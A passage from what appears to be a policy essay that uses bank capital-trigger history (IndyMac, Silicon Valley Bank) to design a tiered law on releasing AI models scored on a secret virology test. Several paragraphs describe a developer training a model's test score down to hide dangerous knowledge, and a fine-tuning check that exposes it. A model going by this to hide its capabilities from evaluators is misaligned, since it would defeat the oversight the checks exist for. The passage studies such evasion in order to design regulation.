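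The crisis that began in 2007 supported this warning. Eliana Balla, Edward Prescott and John Walter (2015), in *Did the Financial Reforms of the Early 1990s Fail?*, found that, relative to the banks' size, the FDIC lost more on failed banks than it had in the crisis before the reform. The US Government Accountability Office (2011) reached a similar view in *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* and recommended considering triggers that respond earlier than capital does. These results show that a rule that forces officials to act can still do so too late. They don't prove that the law failed, since the later crisis hit property loans especially hard and supervisors without a mandatory trigger might have waited even longer.

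One supervisor also helped a bank game the trigger. In May 2008, a senior official at the federal savings-bank regulator let IndyMac record $18 million from its parent company as if the money had arrived by the end of March. That kept the bank in the top capital category, where it could take deposits through brokers without the FDIC's permission. IndyMac failed in July and cost the insurance fund more than $10 billion. The law had removed the official's discretion over what happened to a bank with low capital, but he still had some influence over how much capital the bank reported.

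Silicon Valley Bank showed the opposite problem in 2023. It was in the top category until shortly before it failed, because the rules let it leave large losses on unsold bonds out of its regulatory capital. Supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank and could have acted on them, but no trigger forced them to.

For AI, this history supports using a mandatory trigger as a minimum and keeping officials responsible for dangers it misses. It also suggests that the person who decides what happens to a developer shouldn't control the scoring method.

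### The virology test under a combined law

The law in the running example could combine these devices. An outside laboratory would run a secret version of the virology test, giving the model tools and several attempts at each question, and would update the questions regularly. A public fund would pay the laboratory. The regulator would decide on releases, and a separate safety institute with its own access to the models would have to agree to any exception.

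| Score | What happens | What officials can change |
|---|---|---|
| Below 35% | The developer may release the model | The regulator can open a review if it has other evidence of danger |
| 35% to 44% | The regulator reviews the model before release | The regulator can approve, add conditions or refuse |
| Above 44% | The law bars release | Regulator and institute can jointly allow an exception, with published reasons, for six months |

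The developer whose model scored 47% can no longer solve its problem by training the score down to 41%, because 41% still leads to a review. The reviewers could briefly train the model on virology. If its score returns to 47% much faster than a model never trained on virology could learn the subject, the developer probably hid the knowledge instead of removing it. To avoid the review, the developer would have to get the model's score below 35% on questions the developer has never seen.

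An honest developer with a model at 47% could apply for an exception and cite the trial by Hong and colleagues. The institute should then ask whether a result from older models applies to this one. It might run its own trial, but eight weeks of laboratory work would delay the product's release, and the developer would press for a quicker answer. The regulator is most likely to give in at this point. Requiring the institute's agreement reduces that risk only if the institute's staff don't depend on the developer for future access or jobs.

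Another model might score 20% on virology but be very good at running laboratory equipment. The test would clear it, but the regulator could still open a review if somebody reported the ability. The law would therefore also need incident reports, protection for employees who speak up, and some random reviews of models with low scores.

Legislators would have to decide what happens if a review isn't finished on time. If the model could go on sale automatically, a developer would benefit from submitting more pages than officials could read by the deadline. If it had to wait indefinitely, officials could block a company without ever giving a reason. A reasonable compromise is to keep the model off the market but let the developer ask a court to set a date for the decision.

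The six-month limit on exceptions works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers and can withdraw it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies people make. For a model above 44%, the law should therefore allow exceptions only for access through the developer's own service.
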